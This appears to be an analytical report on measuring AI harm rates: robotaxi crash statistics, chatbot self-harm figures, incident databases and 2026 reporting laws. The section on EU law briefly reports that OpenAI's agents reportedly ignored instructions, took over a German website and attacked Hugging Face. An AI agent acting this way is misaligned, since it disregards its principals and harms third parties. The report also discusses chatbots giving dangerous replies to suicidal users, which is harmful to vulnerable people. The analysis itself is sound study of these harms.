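- **Quality and validity:** match the two sets of data on both crashes and exposure; aim for accuracy, but understate the automated system's safety where bias remains; prefer outcomes that researchers can measure directly; transform the data where direct measures fall short; and quantify the uncertainty.
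- **Transparency:** cite every data source; describe what both sets of data contain; describe the vehicles and where they operate; document each step of the analysis; and state the limitations.
- **Interpretation:** build on earlier research; ask a specific question; draw only conclusions that the study's design supports; take care when inferring serious crashes from minor ones; and report crashes per mile, not miles per crash.

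Miles per crash makes improvements hard to compare. Suppose one fleet drives 1 million miles per crash against a benchmark of 750,000, and another drives 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000. Both exceed their benchmarks by 250,000 miles per crash, but the first has 25 per cent fewer crashes per mile than its benchmark and the second has 50 per cent fewer.

Tesla's comparison fails the first recommendation, on both crashes and exposure, and also the last. Waymo's comparison follows most of the recommendations, which is unsurprising because Scanlon and several other authors worked at Waymo. Teoh and Kidd of IIHS were also authors, so the IIHS study isn't entirely independent of Waymo's methods. However, the advice to understate safety when in doubt works against the companies' interests.

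### Checking miles that only the operator has

No outsider has independently measured Waymo's mileage. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) took mileage for Waymo and its former rival Cruise from filings with California regulators and compared their crash rates in San Francisco with those of human ride-hailing drivers. This avoided relying on figures the companies had chosen to publish, but the companies had still supplied the numbers in the filings. Insurance claims provide an outside check on the harms. Using Waymo's figure of about 25 million miles, the insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than for human drivers.

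Outsiders can still calculate how wrong Waymo's mileage would have to be for its crash rate to match the human rate in the IIHS study. The 64 crashes would have had to happen in about 16 million miles instead of 50 million, which means Waymo would have had to overstate its mileage more than threefold.

Jang avoids mileage by using rear-end crashes. The car in front is often hit only because it is there, so the number of times a group of cars is hit from behind roughly measures how much that group is on the road. Jang divides the number of crashes in which a group's cars hit other cars from behind by the number in which other cars hit them. This ratio is 1 for human drivers and 0.12 for driverless vehicles (95 per cent interval 0.05 to 0.23). The method would make driverless vehicles look safer than they are if they braked abruptly and so were hit more often, though Jang found no sign of this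 in the data.

The same idea gives a crude test of Waymo's mileage. In the IIHS study, other cars hit a Waymo from behind in 13 two-vehicle crashes. At the human rate of 0.43 per million miles, that many crashes would take about 30 million miles, not 50 million. The most likely explanation is that drivers hit Waymos less often than they hit each other, though with only 13 crashes, chance alone could nearly explain the gap. Even if Waymo had driven only 30 million miles, its overall crash rate would have been almost half the human rate.

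Teoh and colleagues want the government to require every operator to report its miles by month, place and type of supervision. Outsiders have little data on driverless companies other than Waymo. Jang's rear-end ratio for those companies is 0.14, but the interval runs from 0 to 0.45.

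## Harm per message, per user and per conversation: chatbots

Robotaxis and human drivers share a unit of exposure, the mile, but chatbots have no agreed unit. Companies count messages, conversations and users, and one person can add a thousand to the message count but only one to the user count.

### OpenAI's figures

The most widely quoted figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates how many users and messages show signs of three kinds of distress. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. OpenAI's post gives no message count, so the last column assumes the average user sends 25 messages a week.

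| Signs of | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages | Messages per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% | 10 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% | 2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% | 6 million |

The number of messages doesn't determine the number of people. Ten million messages could come from 1.2 million people who sent about eight each, or from 10 million people who sent one each. For suicide, the message figure also counts implicit signs, while the user figure counts only explicit ones. Adding up the column of people would count some users more than once, because some show more than one kind of distress. The number showing at least one kind is somewhere between 1.2 million and 3 million.

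All of these numbers depend on software that searches for rare conversations. If it wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 unaffected users, it would produce 800,000 false positives a week, two thirds of the 1.2 million reported. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to find enough real cases, but doesn't estimate the number of false positives.

ABC7 News also reported that ChatGPT fails to direct people to help 9 per cent of the time. This misreads a test in which the latest version of GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, behaved as intended in 91 per cent of more than 1,000 conversations. OpenAI had chosen the conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, and warned that the error rates were "not representative of average production traffic". The 9 per cent is a share of these hard cases, so it can't be multiplied by 1.2 million people.

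OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) gives no new figure for the share of users or messages. It reports that safe replies improved by 50 per cent in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. If that is a proportional rise, at most two thirds of the replies were safe beforehand, and the cut in unsafe replies depends on the starting rate. A rise from 60 to 90 per cent safe would cut unsafe replies by three quarters, while a rise from 20 to 30 per cent would cut them by an eighth.

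In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the company gave no breakdown and no figure for an earlier quarter. The number would rise if more users made threats, if more people used ChatGPT, or if OpenAI became quicker to call the police. The count is also a poor guide to suicide risk, because OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that it was not referring self-harm cases. The company plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027. Google had released no comparable figure for its Gemini chatbot by May 2026, according to Mengesha and colleagues.

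### Messages, conversations, user-weeks and people

A conversation consists of messages, and one person may have several conversations in a week. A user-week is a week in which one person uses the chatbot, so someone who uses it every week for a year contributes 52 user-weeks. The population also includes people who never use the chatbot.

A rate per message hides harm that builds up in one person. Suppose that one in every 1,000 replies to people in crisis is dangerous, and that each reply is independent of the others. The chance that someone receives at least one dangerous reply is

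1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

where *p* is the failure rate per reply and *n* is the number of replies. Someone who gets 10 replies has a 1 per cent chance of a dangerous one. After 1,000 replies the chance is 63 per cent, and after 3,000 it is 95 per cent. The rate per message is 0.1 per cent throughout.

Treating messages in a conversation as independent is probably too generous. heise's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* quotes OpenAI's admission that ChatGPT may correctly point a user to a suicide hotline at first but go wrong after many messages. OpenAI later estimated that its latest models were more than 95 per cent reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. At 95 per cent, a person who had 20 such conversations would have a 64 per cent chance of at least one failure, if failures were independent across conversations.

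A California family sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam Raine. According to an account of the complaint in the AI Incident Database, Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, and over a few months and thousands of chats it became his closest confidant. The case has not been decided on the basis of a harm rate, but if every allegation were true, it would add one death to the numerator of a per-message rate and thousands of messages to the denominator.

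A question that seems ordinary on its own may mean something different if the same person talked about suicide in another conversation the week before. In May 2026 OpenAI described short "safety summaries" that let ChatGPT take such earlier warning signs into account. An evaluator who samples individual messages would miss failures to account for these signs, however many messages they read.

Weekly shares also can't be added up to give a yearly share. Multiplying 0.15 per cent by 52 gives 7.8 per cent, or 62 million people, which would be right only if a completely different group were at risk every week. If the same 1.2 million people were at risk all year, the yearly figure would still be 1.2 million. In general:

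people affected in a year = 52 × people affected in a week ÷ average number of weeks each person is affected

If the average were four weeks, about 15.6 million people would be affected in a year. OpenAI could calculate the average from its own records, but outsiders have to guess.

### A question in four parts

Mengesha and colleagues turned OpenAI's weekly share into yearly totals for the United States. They started with a fixed question format, "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?", modelled on one doctors use to frame clinical questions. For suicide and self-harm, they filled it in as follows.

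- **Subject:** conversations between US users and chatbots.
- **Opportunity:** the user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm.
- **Risk event:** the chatbot encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them.
- **Timeframe:** a calendar year.

The subject and opportunity define the denominator, and the risk event defines the numerator. Changing the subject to teenagers, or the risk event to deaths, would give a different, equally valid question. The risk event here is a bad reply, which may or may not injure anyone, so it is more like a test driver taking over from self-driving software than a crash.

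The next step is to estimate whether exposure and the harm rate each rose or fell between two periods, which gives four possible trajectories.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm rate rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm rate falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

Mengesha and colleagues label a harm "Unclassifiable" if the evidence can't establish a direction. They gave that label to three of the five harms they examined: cyberattacks on large financial firms, wrongful arrests after facial recognition, and investment scams that use deepfakes.

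By one estimate, weekly US chatbot users grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. Taking 0.15 per cent of each week's users and adding up the weeks gives about 4 million conversations at risk in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. These totals actually count user-weeks. Someone with three such conversations in one week counts once, and someone with one conversation that lasts three weeks counts three times. If each person appeared in four weeks on average, the totals would represent about 1 million people in 2024 and 3 million in 2025.

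They then assumed that chatbots gave a bad reply in 60 per cent of these conversations until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent from October. These rates give the totals of 2.4 million bad conversations for 2024 and 4 million for 2025. Because exposure rose while the rate fell, the trajectory is Mitigating.

Their simulation gives Mitigating a weight of 58.6 per cent, Escalating 9.8 per cent and Unclassifiable 31.6 per cent. If each harm estimate could be out by a factor of 2 and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, there is about an 82 per cent chance that the rate fell and a 14 per cent chance that it rose. The method takes the difference, 68 per cent, splits it between Mitigating and Escalating in the ratio 82 to 14, and assigns the rest to Unclassifiable, so the weights aren't ordinary probabilities.

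### How well the estimate holds up

The assumed failure rates, 20 and 8 per cent, are the weakest part of these estimates. They are close to the 23 and 9 per cent failure rates of two versions of GPT-5 on OpenAI's deliberately difficult test. Ordinary conversations probably go wrong less often, which would make the totals of 2.4 million and 4 million too high. If bad replies were a tenth as common in real use, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000.

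The trend could still be right despite this error if real failures fell in proportion to test failures. There is some evidence that they did. Between the August and October versions of GPT-5, failures on the test fell by 61 per cent, and OpenAI estimated that failures in real traffic fell by 65 per cent.

The comparison with GPT-4o, an older model, is more worrying. Mengesha and colleagues report that bad replies fell from 60 per cent to 8 per cent, a drop of 87 per cent. But clinicians found that the October version of GPT-5 gave only 52 per cent fewer bad answers than GPT-4o. Clinicians also disagreed about whether a reply was acceptable in roughly a quarter of cases, so any measured failure rate depends partly on who did the marking.

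Applying OpenAI's figures to every company also became less reliable as OpenAI's share of users fell from about 80 per cent to 60 per cent over the two years. The estimate also assumes that 0.15 per cent of users were at risk throughout, a figure OpenAI first published in October 2025. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the company had not previously searched conversations for signs of self-harm.

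The table changes these assumptions one at a time, using approximate monthly user numbers.

| Assumption | Bad conversations, 2024 | Bad conversations, 2025 | Rate, 2024 | Rate, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 2.4 million | 4.0 million | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Other companies' chatbots never improved | 2.4 million | 5.1 million | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| All chatbots improved only in October, by 52% | 2.4 million | 5.8 million | 0.60 | 0.48 |
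| Only ChatGPT improved, in October, by 52% | 2.4 million | 6.3 million | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 0.30% of users were at risk in 2024 | 4.8 million | 4.0 million | 0.60 | 0.33 |

The rate falls in every row, but in the fourth it falls by only 12 per cent, which is far too little to be confident about with data this rough. The change in the last row does not affect the rate, but it reverses the trend in the total. The share of users at risk cancels out of the rate because it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator. The published rate is therefore, in effect, an average of the assumed failure percentages, and OpenAI's 0.15 per cent has no influence on it.

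Yearly totals also hide what happened during 2025. On the published assumptions, the yearly total of bad conversations rose, but nearly four fifths of that year's bad conversations took place before August. The weekly total fell from roughly 140,000 in July to about 30,000 in December, the same as in January 2024, when chatbots had a seventh as many users. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a period.

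### Teenagers in the average

Most of the prominent suicide cases that mention chatbots involve teenagers, and Mengesha and colleagues say their estimate may hide differences by age. Suppose that teenagers had a tenth of the 12 million conversations at risk in 2025, and that chatbots still gave them bad replies 60 per cent of the time. If the rate for adults had fallen to 30 per cent, the overall rate would be 33 per cent, even though the rate for teenagers had not improved.

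Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) found that 12 per cent of American teenagers had got emotional support from a chatbot. Many teenagers also use chatbots designed to play a character. Character.AI, the largest such service, had about 45 million monthly users in 2025. Egypt Independent reports that the company has since stopped teenagers from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. If teenagers were its most vulnerable users, its harm rate would fall without any change in how it treats adults. Some of the risk may have moved with the teenagers to other chatbots.

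OpenAI can now calculate rates for teenagers alone. According to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), users it believes are under 18 automatically get a separate version. In October 2026 it published its first report on how teenagers use ChatGPT. 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news story based on Reuters, reports that they use it for under 15 minutes a day on average, and that fewer than 2 per cent use it for more than three hours at a stretch. The average is a poor guide to the risk for a teenager who talks to ChatGPT for three hours a night, and the small group of such users may account for much of the harm.

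OpenAI's safeguards for this group are in dispute. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published the same week, reports that testers discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen newly linked accounts without triggering any alerts to parents. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active after a parent links an account, and that most of the tests had probably finished by then. The testers said that some accounts had been linked long enough for alerts to be active, and that only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations produced them. If there were 13 accounts, getting no alerts would be compatible with a true alert rate of up to about 20 per cent. The test is too small to measure the rate precisely, but it is strong evidence that alerts do not usually work on new accounts.

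### Two harms or 110,025

Mengesha and colleagues also looked for a minimum number of harms in two public collections of news reports, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor. They used a language model to find matching entries in the AI Incident Database and estimate how many harms each described.

| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database: harms described in matching entries | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | × 5,000–55,000 |
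| AI Incident Database: matching entries | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| AI Incident Database: entries about one person | 2 | 6 | × 3 |
| OECD monitor: matching entries | 8 | 77 | × 10 |
| OECD monitor: people harmed, without duplicates or general stories | 1 | 4 | × 4 |
| Estimate based on OpenAI's figures | 2.4 million | 4.0 million | × 1.7 |

Half of the 12 entries for 2025 concern individuals who died, harmed themselves or had suicidal thoughts. Three describe safety tests in which researchers got chatbots to give bad replies, with no user at risk. The other three are general stories about many users, and two of them account for nearly all of the increase from 2 to at least 10,014. One is an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote self-harm and other dangers, and the other is OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking.

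OpenAI's statement describes exposure, the number of people who might be harmed by a bad reply. Counting those people as harmed put the denominator into the numerator and made the company's decision to publish look like a sudden rise in injuries. A company that published nothing would have added no harms to the count. The same method gave between 23 and 970,166 victims of deepfake investment scams in 2025, a range too wide to be useful.

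Mengesha and colleagues use the database counts only as a lower bound, and even 110,025 is far below 4 million, so the jump hardly affects their result. An analyst who took the counts at face value would conclude that chatbots had become thousands of times more harmful in a year. The six individual cases are a more reliable minimum, though news coverage and lawsuits strongly influence which cases reach a database.

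### How many would have been at risk anyway?

None of these figures shows that chatbots cause suicidal thoughts. If 4 per cent of people had a two-week suicidal crisis each year, and everyone in crisis mentioned it to a chatbot, about 0.15 per cent of users would show signs of one in any given week (4 per cent × 2 ÷ 52), even if chatbots had no effect on anyone. These numbers are invented, but they show why OpenAI's 0.15 per cent needs to be compared with the rate among similar people who don't use chatbots.

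That comparison is difficult because people in distress may be more likely to turn to a chatbot. EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* cites an estimate that 23.4 per cent of American adults had a mental illness in the past year. It also cites a survey of 499 adults with an ongoing mental health condition who had used chatbots, 49 per cent of whom used them for mental health support. Because the survey covered only people with a condition, the 49 per cent can't be applied to chatbot users in general.

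The same difficulty affects research on heavy use. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes "troubling findings" about heavy users from a study by MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, and adds that some people at OpenAI thought the study was too small and poorly designed. Loneliness may lead people to talk to chatbots more, and heavy use may also make them lonelier. Separating these effects requires a trial that assigns people to different amounts of use, or a careful comparison of similar people, as in estimates of attributable deaths.

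The evidence for benefit is also indirect. Of the 499 people surveyed, 90 per cent gave accessibility as a main reason for using chatbots for support and 70 per cent gave affordability, but these answers don't show whether they got better. The MIT lab found that a newer model responded much better in simulated mental health crises, but this finding is about the model's replies rather than their effect on patients.

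Individual cases can be just as hard to interpret. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old public health analyst who was already anxious and sleeping badly in the autumn of 2024. She told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but not her parents, her best friend or her therapist. If she would otherwise have told nobody, the chatbot may have made little difference or given her some comfort. If she would otherwise have told her therapist, it may have deprived her of the chance of treatment, even if every reply was kind and included a hotline number. In that case, a reviewer checking the replies one by one would find no error.

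Whether chatbots do more harm than good depends on both the harm they cause and the harm they prevent. Suppose 1,000 people in a large group of users would have died by suicide in a year without chatbots, and chatbots prevent 100 of those deaths but cause 60 others. Deaths would fall to 960. Families might sue over some of the 60 deaths caused, and journalists might report them, but nobody could identify the 100 people whose deaths were prevented.

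## What AI incident reports record, and what they lack

When a family sues over a death or a newspaper reports one, the case may enter a public database of AI incidents. People use these databases to judge whether AI is becoming more dangerous, but an entry supplies at most the numerator of a harm rate. New laws in Europe and the United States require some companies to report incidents to the authorities, but don't require them to report a denominator.

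### How an event becomes an entry

Two of the three main databases, the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository, rely on the public to send in news stories. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) describes how editors review each submission and may file several stories under one incident. By October 2025, the AIID held 1,200 incidents drawn from 5,300 reports. The third, the OECD's monitor, uses software to search the web for news and group related articles.

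Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) explain in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that the AIID counts alleged harms and near misses as incidents. For example, it included Uber's self-driving cars running red lights, although nobody was hurt. The AIID classifies flaws that have not yet caused harm separately as "issues", which the OECD calls hazards.

Deciding where one incident ends and the next begins is harder. In the Netherlands, an algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against families who claimed childcare benefits. An editor could count this as one incident or as one per family, and nobody knows exactly when the harm began or ended. In mid-2023, volunteers submitted an American investigation into more than 736 crashes linked to Tesla's Autopilot. Entered separately, those crashes would have outnumbered the 547 incidents then in the database.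 Lavender, the Israeli targeting software, also has a single entry, although it reportedly marked 37,000 people.

The same event can also appear in more than one database. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged all three and removed the duplicates. They treated a harmful event and any later lawsuits as one incident, and screened out OECD stories in which no harm had occurred. That left 9,001 incidents from 2016 to September 2026, of which 6,129 appeared only in the OECD's monitor.

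Merging the three databases doesn't reveal the incidents that all of them missed. Capture–recapture, which uses the overlap between lists to estimate how many deaths are missing, would work badly here because all three databases rely heavily on the press. An event that no journalist covered is likely to be missing from all three.

### Why the count rises

The number of entries depends on three things:

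recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harms recorded

An incident database can gain more entries even as each use of a system becomes less dangerous. Suppose people use a system a million times in one year, one use in 1,000 causes harm, and the database records one harm in 100. It gains 10 entries. The next year people use the system 5 million times, one use in 2,000 causes harm, and growing press interest raises the share of harms recorded to three in 100. The database gains 75 entries. That is 7.5 times as many, although the true number of harms rose only 2.5 times, from 1,000 to 2,500, and the risk per use halved. The count can be distorted further because one entry may describe one harm or thousands, as in the chatbot self-harm data.

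Readers often overlook these differences. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* describes a post on the AIID's blog that called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian ran a headline about fraud "on an industrial scale" and attributed the finding to a study. Deepfake fraud may well have reached that scale, but a blog post about news stories can't show that it has.

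The share of harms recorded can rise or fall. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the insurance analysis, notes that public interest in AI brings in more reports, while individual failures may attract less coverage as they become routine. It suggests that the underreporting effect is probably much stronger.

### The news record against California's collision reports

Self-driving cars are a rare case in which a news-based record can be checked against a mandatory one. California requires companies that test automated vehicles on its public roads to report each collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compared the collision reports with 75 self-driving incidents in the AIID, which came from 565 news reports between July 2014 and February 2025.

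From 2019 onwards, the AIID never recorded more than four incidents in a month, while the state received as many as 22 collision reports. A gap is unsurprising, because newspapers ignore minor collisions. The more serious problem is that the two monthly counts hardly rose and fell together. Their correlation was 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Shifting the AIID counts by two months to allow for slow reporting raised the correlation only to 0.20, which could still be due to chance.

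The researchers also sorted each month into one of six phases, ranging from no known incidents through rapid growth to a low, controlled rate. The two series were in the same phase in 15 per cent of months, compared with about 10 per cent expected by chance. A program for detecting sudden changes found three in the news series and five in the state's, and only two of them coincided. The news series did not show three changes that the researchers link to the pandemic and to the suspension of the robotaxi company Cruise.

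On average, 170 days passed between an event and its report, so a count of the most recent six months would show a fall in incidents that might disappear once later reports are added. For deepfakes since 2021, the median delay was one day, so comparing recent trends across kinds of AI harm is also risky.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AIID. Its 75 incidents include some with Tesla's supervised system and some outside California, which don't belong in a comparison with the state's reports. The paper also gives the shared period as 85 months, but its stated dates span only 74. Cleaner data might have produced a better match, but a series with no incidents in more than half its months was very unlikely to track the state's closely.

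Dividing the AIID's incidents by California's mileage gave a rate that fell between December 2020 and November 2024, while the raw count stayed flat. The paper concludes that growth in driving, rather than worsening safety, explains the number of incidents. That is plausible, but the fall in the rate was not statistically significant.

The paper proposes having experts read the entries instead of relying on a formula. Its authors used Waymo's first reported incident in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and Cruise's exit after a crash in October 2023 to mark when the amount of driving changed. The entries contain the names, places and dates needed for such a reading. However, the authors already knew what had happened, so the exercise doesn't show that experts would have spotted the changes at the time.

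Deepfakes have no equivalent of the state's mileage figures, so the researchers substituted GitHub stars, the bookmarks programmers give to software they like. They counted stars for eight popular tools and halved the weight of each star every two years. After they also adjusted for public interest, incidents relative to stars jumped in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged. But one person who gives a tool a single star can make thousands of fake videos with it, and a popular tool may produce very few scams. The researchers acknowledge that their result describes reporting relative to the availability of tools, not the risk from each use.

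### Incidents against usage

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* tried to build a measure like deaths per mile for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Its incident index averages four series: entries in the AIID, lawsuits, OpenAI's records of harmful content, and Anthropic's records of banned accounts and reported child abuse material. Its usage index combines the number of ChatGPT and Gemini users, messages sent to ChatGPT, the volume of text models process, and business spending on access to models, with double weight on spending. Both indices start at 1 in 2023.

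By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.8 and the usage index 19.3, so incidents relative to usage had fallen by about 80 per cent. The paper also compared some of the series in pairs.

| Harm measure | Usage measure | Growth in harm measure | Growth in usage | Harm per unit of use, as a share of its starting level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident index | Usage index | × 3.8 | × 19.3 | 20% |
| AIID incidents | Business spending | about × 2 | × 25 | 9% |
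| Lawsuits | Business spending | about × 3 | × 25 | 12% |
| OpenAI's content actions and reports, 2024–25 only | ChatGPT messages | × 5.1 | × 5.8 | 88% |

The last row covers one year instead of two, but it is the only comparison in which the harms and the usage come from the same company. It shows a fall of about an eighth. The fall is hard to interpret, because a company that gets better at detecting misuse records more of it. In the AIID and lawsuit rows, the denominator is business spending, which could rise sharply even if people didn't use chatbots any more than before.

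The researchers recalculated the trend after leaving out one or two of the series at a time, and it was downward in 44 of 45 versions. That shows the result doesn't depend on any single source, but it can't correct an error common to the sources. If the share of incidents that came to light had also fallen by 80 per cent, the apparent improvement would disappear. The researchers did not measure that share.

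The paper has only three annual data points, and it describes the incident index, which mixes real, prevented and alleged harms, as the weaker of the ratio's two inputs. It also stresses that the ratio measures neither the absolute level of risk nor the size of the losses. The worst incidents seem to be getting worse, from a refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. A ratio that gives a refund dispute the same weight as a death could fall while the damage per use rises.

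### What companies tell investors

Companies listed in the United States must tell investors about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues tested how well this requirement covers AI harms by comparing 1,901 incidents with the filings the companies involved made before and after each one. Two AI models labelled the incidents and the relevant passages by type of risk, and a human check on samples found close agreement.

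In half of the cases, the company did not mention that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing. Filings covered harms that might cost the company money much more often. They mentioned the relevant risk for 67 per cent of system failures, such as false answers and security flaws, but for only 2 per cent of harms to society, such as disinformation. Companies themselves reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents.

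Disclosure has become more common. The share of incidents whose type of risk never appeared in disclosures fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026. But a disclosure only had to mention the same type of risk to match an incident, so a general warning that AI might make mistakes could count, even though it gives neither the number of harms nor the amount of use. The comparison also leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

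### What the law requires in December 2026

The main legal regimes differ a good deal in what triggers a report, but none requires a company to include a measure of exposure.

| | What triggers a report | Exposure data required | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or other serious harm involving a high-risk AI system | No | Reports go to national authorities, not the public |
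| EU AI Act, Article 55, and its code of practice | The same harms involving the most powerful general-purpose models | No | Reports go to the EU's AI Office, not the public |
| California, SB 53 | Catastrophic harm and a few other severe events | No | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 2027 | Severe events similar to California's | No | Annual report by a state office |
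| OECD common reporting framework | Nothing, since it is a voluntary template | No | Depends on who adopts it |

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights (DLA Piper, 2025). One death is enough, so in principle the definition could cover a suicide to which a chatbot contributed.

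Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The provider must notify the authority in the country where the incident happened, normally within 15 days, or ten if somebody has died. The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template in September 2025. According to Latham & Watkins, it expected the final guidance to apply from 2 August 2026.

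That date probably no longer means much. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). It postponed sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the main group of high-risk systems (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Article 73 is in a different chapter, so its start date appears not to have moved. But the postponed sections contain the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Until they apply, there may be little or nothing that providers must report under Article 73.

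Article 55 of the EU AI Act, already in force, requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds deadlines of two to 15 days depending on the harm. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, notes that the code also expects companies to consider near misses when they reassess their risks, although the Act never mentions them.

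Two events in 2026 showed how much discretion remains in incident reporting. In May, thousands of OpenAI's agents reportedly ignored instructions and took over a German website. OpenAI filed a report, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). Hennis doubts that it had to, since nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed. Constantin (2026) adds, in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, that the code's deadlines don't cover this kind of event. The Commission said it had received no official report from OpenAI about the other event, the "RubyGems" security incident. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before it has to be reported.

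A count of official reports would therefore also depend on how cautious each company's lawyers were. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

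In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information on how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Those answers would give a better numerator, but comparing the two companies fairly would also require the number of tasks or hours their agents had run. The AI Act uses the number of registered users as one criterion for deciding whether a model poses systemic risk, but it doesn't require companies to report that number alongside an incident.

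California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets a much higher threshold. Developers of frontier models must report harm from a catastrophic risk, which generally means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They must also report deaths or injuries that follow the theft of a model or a loss of control over it, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. They normally have 15 days to report to the state's emergency services office, and must give the date, a plain description of the event, the reason it qualifies and whether the company was using the model internally. An ordinary chatbot error, even a fatal one, would probably not qualify.

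New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's approach closely, but with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Because both laws concern rare disasters, their annual reports will probably contain very few incidents, and readers could learn little about everyday harm from a year without any.

The OECD's framework could cover far more events because it is a common format for describing incidents of any severity. Most of its 29 criteria are about the event, the harm and the system. The European Commission says it is trying to align its approach with the framework.

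Military use largely falls outside these duties. The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lawful activity by the federal government. A mistaken strike on a target chosen with AI would therefore be unlikely to produce a report under either law. The public databases don't exclude military use, which is why Lavender has an entry.

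### Proposals for what a report should contain

Dixon and Frase wanted to combine mandatory reports from companies with voluntary ones and reports from the public. They warned that inconsistent data would be useless for statistics. In January 2025, CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, published their follow-up, which proposed standard contents for a report. Its summary lists the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the circumstances, but not how widely people used the system.

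Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied incident reporting in nine safety-critical American industries, including aviation and nuclear power. They identified seven choices that designers of a reporting system have to make.

- whether the aim is to learn from incidents or to hold somebody accountable
- who submits and receives reports
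- whether the system covers safety, rights or security
- whether it includes hazards and near misses as well as harm
- whether reporting is mandatory
- whether reporters stay anonymous
- what the recipient does afterwards

AI incident reports don't record exposure. The omission makes sense if the aim is to learn from individual failures, because an investigator can find out why a plane's engine failed without knowing how many flights there were that year. The omission matters more to a regulator deciding whether a problem is growing.

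Wei and Heim argue that collecting reports from many kinds of people would capture a larger share of harms, because different people see different incidents. One study estimated that US federal reporting systems captured 91 per cent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of the reports and added detail to another 7 per cent that others had also submitted. Analysts can use the 91 per cent estimate to correct the count of collisions, but no comparable estimate exists for AI incidents in general.

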